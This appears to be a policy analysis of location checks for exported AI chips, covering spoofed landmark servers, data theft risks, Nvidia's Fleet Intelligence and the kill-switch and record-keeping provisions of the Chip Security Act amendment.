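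The landmark servers are a second target. Knocking one offline does little harm if others are near enough to take over. Taking control of one and making it report false times is more serious. For example, an uncompromised server in Singapore might measure a reply time of 10 ms while a hijacked server in Hong Kong reports that the same chip replied in 2 ms. The first result puts the chip within 1,500 km of Singapore and the second within 300 km of Hong Kong. The cities are about 2,600 km apart, so one chip could not have produced both results. Either a server is reporting false times or somebody is using a copy of the chip's key. An official who assumed the key had been copied might suspect the lawful owner of smuggling. The simplest protection is to put landmark servers only where chips are allowed to be and to count only proofs that a chip is in a permitted place. False times could still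 help a smuggler under this rule, but they could not incriminate an owner.

A theft of the central record of chips and their users could expose every company in it, while a break-in through the reporting software usually reaches only one. A foreign intelligence service could learn fleet sizes from the record, as it could from a stolen attestation log, and also which ministries and laboratories use the chips. Satellite photographs already show the largest data centres, so the service would learn most about smaller sites and about who uses each site. Changing the keys after a theft would not help the owners, because the stolen information would go out of date only as they moved or replaced their chips, which can take years.

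A regulator can limit the data available to steal. To detect smuggling, it mainly needs a yes-or-no answer on whether each chip is in a permitted location, and it could delete the measurements once it had that answer. It could also leave the detailed records with each company and inspect them on request, so that a thief would have to break into every company separately to get them all. But officials would then find it harder to notice the same chip identity in two companies' records.

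### From lost data to a stopped chip

Critics of location checks often argue that the theft of location data could lead to the loss of the chips themselves. For that to happen, at least one of four things would have to be true.

The firmware might disable a chip when a location check fails, so that the chip works only inside a permitted area. This is called geofencing. It lets an outsider stop the chips by making the check fail, for example by delaying the replies for long enough. A location check used for geofencing has the same weaknesses as an expiring licence.

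The location code might also share a processor or administrator's rights with code that controls the rest of the chip. To take control of the chip, an attacker would then need a flaw in the location code and a way to reach that code. Whether the two pieces of code share either depends on the engineering, and an auditor can check this before the location code goes into service.

People might cut the owner off after a failed check. A regulator could withhold an export licence, or a chip maker could refuse further sales and support. Ordinary faults make this a real concern. If a million exported chips each had one check a day, and one check in 1,000 failed because of network trouble, 1,000 chips would fail every day. If officials looked only at chips that had failed three days in a row, and the failures were independent, they would see a false alarm about once in three years:

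1,000,000 × 0.001³ = 0.001 a day

During an attack, location checks would not fail independently. An intruder who blocked a data centre's connection for three days would put all its chips on the list at once. That pattern should cast doubt on smuggling as the cause, since a smuggler is unlikely to move 50,000 chips overnight, but an automatic penalty would apply anyway.

Finally, an attacker could use stolen location data to plan a different attack, such as sabotage at a site. The data would make that attack easier, but the attacker would still have to carry it out by other means.

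### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a service, Fleet Intelligence, that collects location data, though NVIDIA (2026) describes it mainly as a way to keep large numbers of GPUs running well. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each GPU server. The agent sends readings on power, temperature, performance and hardware errors to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where a dashboard shows the customer's GPUs across all its sites. The service also checks that drivers and firmware are consistent. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that outsiders can audit it.

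Nvidia's software estimates a GPU's position partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the time a chip took to communicate with Nvidia's servers could indicate which country it was in. If Nvidia uses the delay to estimate the chip's position, rather than only to set an upper limit on its distance from a server, someone on the network could distort the result.

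Customers could at first decline to use the service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it would therefore do little against smuggling. By early November 2026, Nvidia was requiring it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would also require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use it. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* quotes the announcement, which describes a secure tool that lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

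Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, fewer than the largest single sites were built to hold. It also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date for the requirement and did not explain exactly how audits would establish a chip's location.

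Fleet Intelligence only reports data, and Jacobs writes that it cannot disable GPUs or change how they behave. This fits Nvidia's argument in August 2025 that kill switches would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). An outsider who took over the cloud service could steal data but would have no command to stop a chip. The agent is one more program on the server that an intruder might exploit. However, Nvidia distributes packages that the agent needs through the same software repository as its drivers, so an intruder who could tamper with the packages there could probably tamper with a driver too. The agent therefore adds little to the risk the owner already faces from a compromised repository.

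The software also collects data on power use and activity over time, which could show when a company was training a large model, information an export audit does not need. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. How much a break-in would reveal about an overseas provider therefore depends on what the new requirement makes the provider share.

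The strength of the evidence also varies between chips. According to *RPM Installation*, NVIDIA's guide to installing the agent, attestation for this purpose works only on Blackwell and newer GPUs, and only outside confidential computing mode. The agent also runs on older Hopper GPUs, but its reports about them lack the chip's own signed proof of identity. An intruder on the server could therefore falsify those reports more easily, perhaps to make a lawful owner's chips appear to be missing. If a regulator insisted on attested reports from this tool as it stands, a provider that rents out Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode would have to turn that mode off, and its customers' data would lose the protection it gives.

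### The Act between May 2025 and December 2026

Nvidia set this requirement itself and could withdraw it. The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. Its wording has changed several times since it was introduced in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed one version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, notes that this version gave officials longer deadlines than the original. Rehman assumes the change was due to pressure from industry, mainly the Semiconductor Industry Association.

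On 28 June 2026, a later version of the Act appeared as a proposed amendment to the House's annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). By mid-October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In early December, Eastland reported that the Chip Security Act and two related bills had undergone "minimal changes" on their way into the combined defence package, which congressional leaders had not yet released. Both chambers still had to pass the package, which they have done every year for half a century. The details below come from the June amendment, and the final law may differ.

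The amendment would give the Secretary of Commerce 210 days to study mechanisms and report to Congress, 270 days to propose rules and one year to make them final. Exported data-centre AI chips would then need a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them to a country of concern. The March version required this "to the maximum extent practicable". The June version requires it only to the extent consistent with the Secretary's recommendations, which gives the department much more discretion. Both versions limit the mechanisms to techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law. That limit and the short deadline favour inspections and existing software.

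The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism. The Secretary could require different ones for different regions and companies.

| Mechanism | New code on the owner's machines | What an outsider could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | None needed | Copies of the audit records |
| Periodic assurances from a US-based or otherwise reliable company that it can account for every chip | None needed | Copies of the company's inventory |
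| Timed replies to a trusted landmark server | Software or firmware | Location data, failed checks and possibly a way into the machine |
| Anything else that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |

The first two would add nothing to the chip for an outsider to hijack, but they have weaknesses as controls on smuggling. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. Exame reports that US prosecutors have accused a group of smugglers of using replica servers to deceive inspectors. If audits prove easy to cheat, the department will have more reason to require timing checks as well.

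### Records, reports and later additions

The amendment would also let the Secretary keep a record of the chips, including "the location and current end-user of each such product". The Secretary could demand information for this record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. The department could choose to record less, but this power goes well beyond the main requirement, which is only to establish whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden.

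The amendment lets the Secretary decide whether companies must report to the Bureau of Industry and Security when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there is evidence of tampering. If the Secretary requires these reports, the rules must allow a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. If an attacker flooded a lawful owner's connection with traffic, the owner could usually find out within a week, but perhaps not within an hour.

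The Secretary could later require more than the first mechanisms. The Secretary would have to assess possible enhancements within two years of the Act becoming law and in each of the three years after that, and could then take up to two more years to require them. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the last assessment would be due at the end of 2031, and a new requirement could follow as late as the end of 2033.

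These assessments must examine "the potential for the introduction of new vulnerabilities into the products". They must also estimate what it would cost someone to tamper with, disable or manipulate chips on a large scale. Comparing that cost with and without the enhancement would give officials a rough measure of the risk it adds. The Secretary must also prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when developing the enhancements.

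The Secretary must assess new vulnerabilities only for the enhancements. For the first round of mechanisms, the amendment requires the Secretary to consult security experts and follow best security practice, but not to specifically study the flaws those mechanisms might introduce. This would matter little if the department began with audits, but beginning with a landmark-server scheme could put new software or firmware on a very large number of machines before anyone had to study its flaws.

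The amendment also provides no quick way to suspend a hijacked mechanism. The Secretary could waive the Act's requirements, but the conditions for a waiver suit a trade dispute better than a security emergency. The Secretary would first have to find that the mechanisms put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice.

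### What the kill-switch clause promises

The amendment's main provisions end with a list of limits. Under the first, "Nothing in this section may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. Because this limit mentions capability, it probably also covers controls that only slow a chip down.

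The word "direct" matters because a law that does not direct an official to do something may still allow it. To rule out a compulsory kill switch, Congress could have written that the Secretary "may not require" one. The earlier draft that CSIS described gave stronger protection because it banned disabling chips without due process.

The clause matters only if the Secretary has some other power to require a kill switch. The most likely source in the amendment is the provision on enhancements, which directs the Secretary to examine ways of preventing tampering and any other suitable method of preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips. A switch that disables a stolen chip is arguably such a method. The same list of limits also does not affect the government's other export-control powers.

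Good arguments support a narrower reading. The Act's stated purpose is to find out whether chips have been diverted, and disabling a chip does not help with that. All four listed mechanisms provide evidence about where chips are. The Secretary must also prioritize cybersecurity when choosing enhancements, and a court might take the kill-switch clause as a sign that Congress did not want kill switches. A chip maker could make a reasonable case against a kill-switch rule, but it would have to win an argument about interpretation that an outright ban would make largely unnecessary.

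Two more exclusions use the same wording. Under the first, nothing directs the Secretary to mandate a location mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware. Like the kill-switch clause, it may still leave the Secretary discretion to do so. The second concerns chips in the United States. Its wording matters less because the Act's requirements apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries.

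American owners might still receive the location code, because chip makers generally prefer to maintain one version of their firmware and drivers. A maker that added a location function for exports might ship it everywhere, switched off in the United States. A flaw in the dormant code could then affect machines that the law doesn't cover. Makers can avoid this problem by delivering the function as a separate program, as Nvidia does with the Fleet Intelligence agent.

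### Which warnings survive the revisions

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy was warning about an early version of the bill, which ordered a study of disabling chips. The June amendment no longer mentions that study, so the Center's warning about a kill switch fits the June text even less well. The warning still has some force when applied to the later enhancements, because the clause that should settle the matter does not clearly do so.

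The Center warned that a location function could be a way into the chip. Whether that warning still applies depends on which checks the Commerce Department chooses. Timing checks could create such an entry point, but audits and company assurances would not. The Center was also concerned about owners having to report tampering with their own chips. That concern is weaker now because the Secretary may leave out the reporting duty and, if it stays in, must allow time for repairs.

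Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued that tracking chips was untested and might not be technically possible, according to Eastland. Nvidia's own announcement makes it hard to maintain that tracking might be impossible, at least for finding roughly where a cooperative customer's chips are. The objection that it is untested is still fair, because nobody has shown that such a system works against a determined smuggler or when an outsider interferes with it.

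The warning that a location system could expose sensitive government and military users still largely holds. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, described its aim as tagging exported chips "so we can tell what country it goes to". A record kept only for that purpose could list each chip's country and leave out the building and the user. The June amendment allows a far more detailed record, and the duty to prioritize confidentiality applies to the enhancements, not to the record. Congress or the department could narrow the record without changing the chips, though investigators tracing smugglers would lose the names of the end users.
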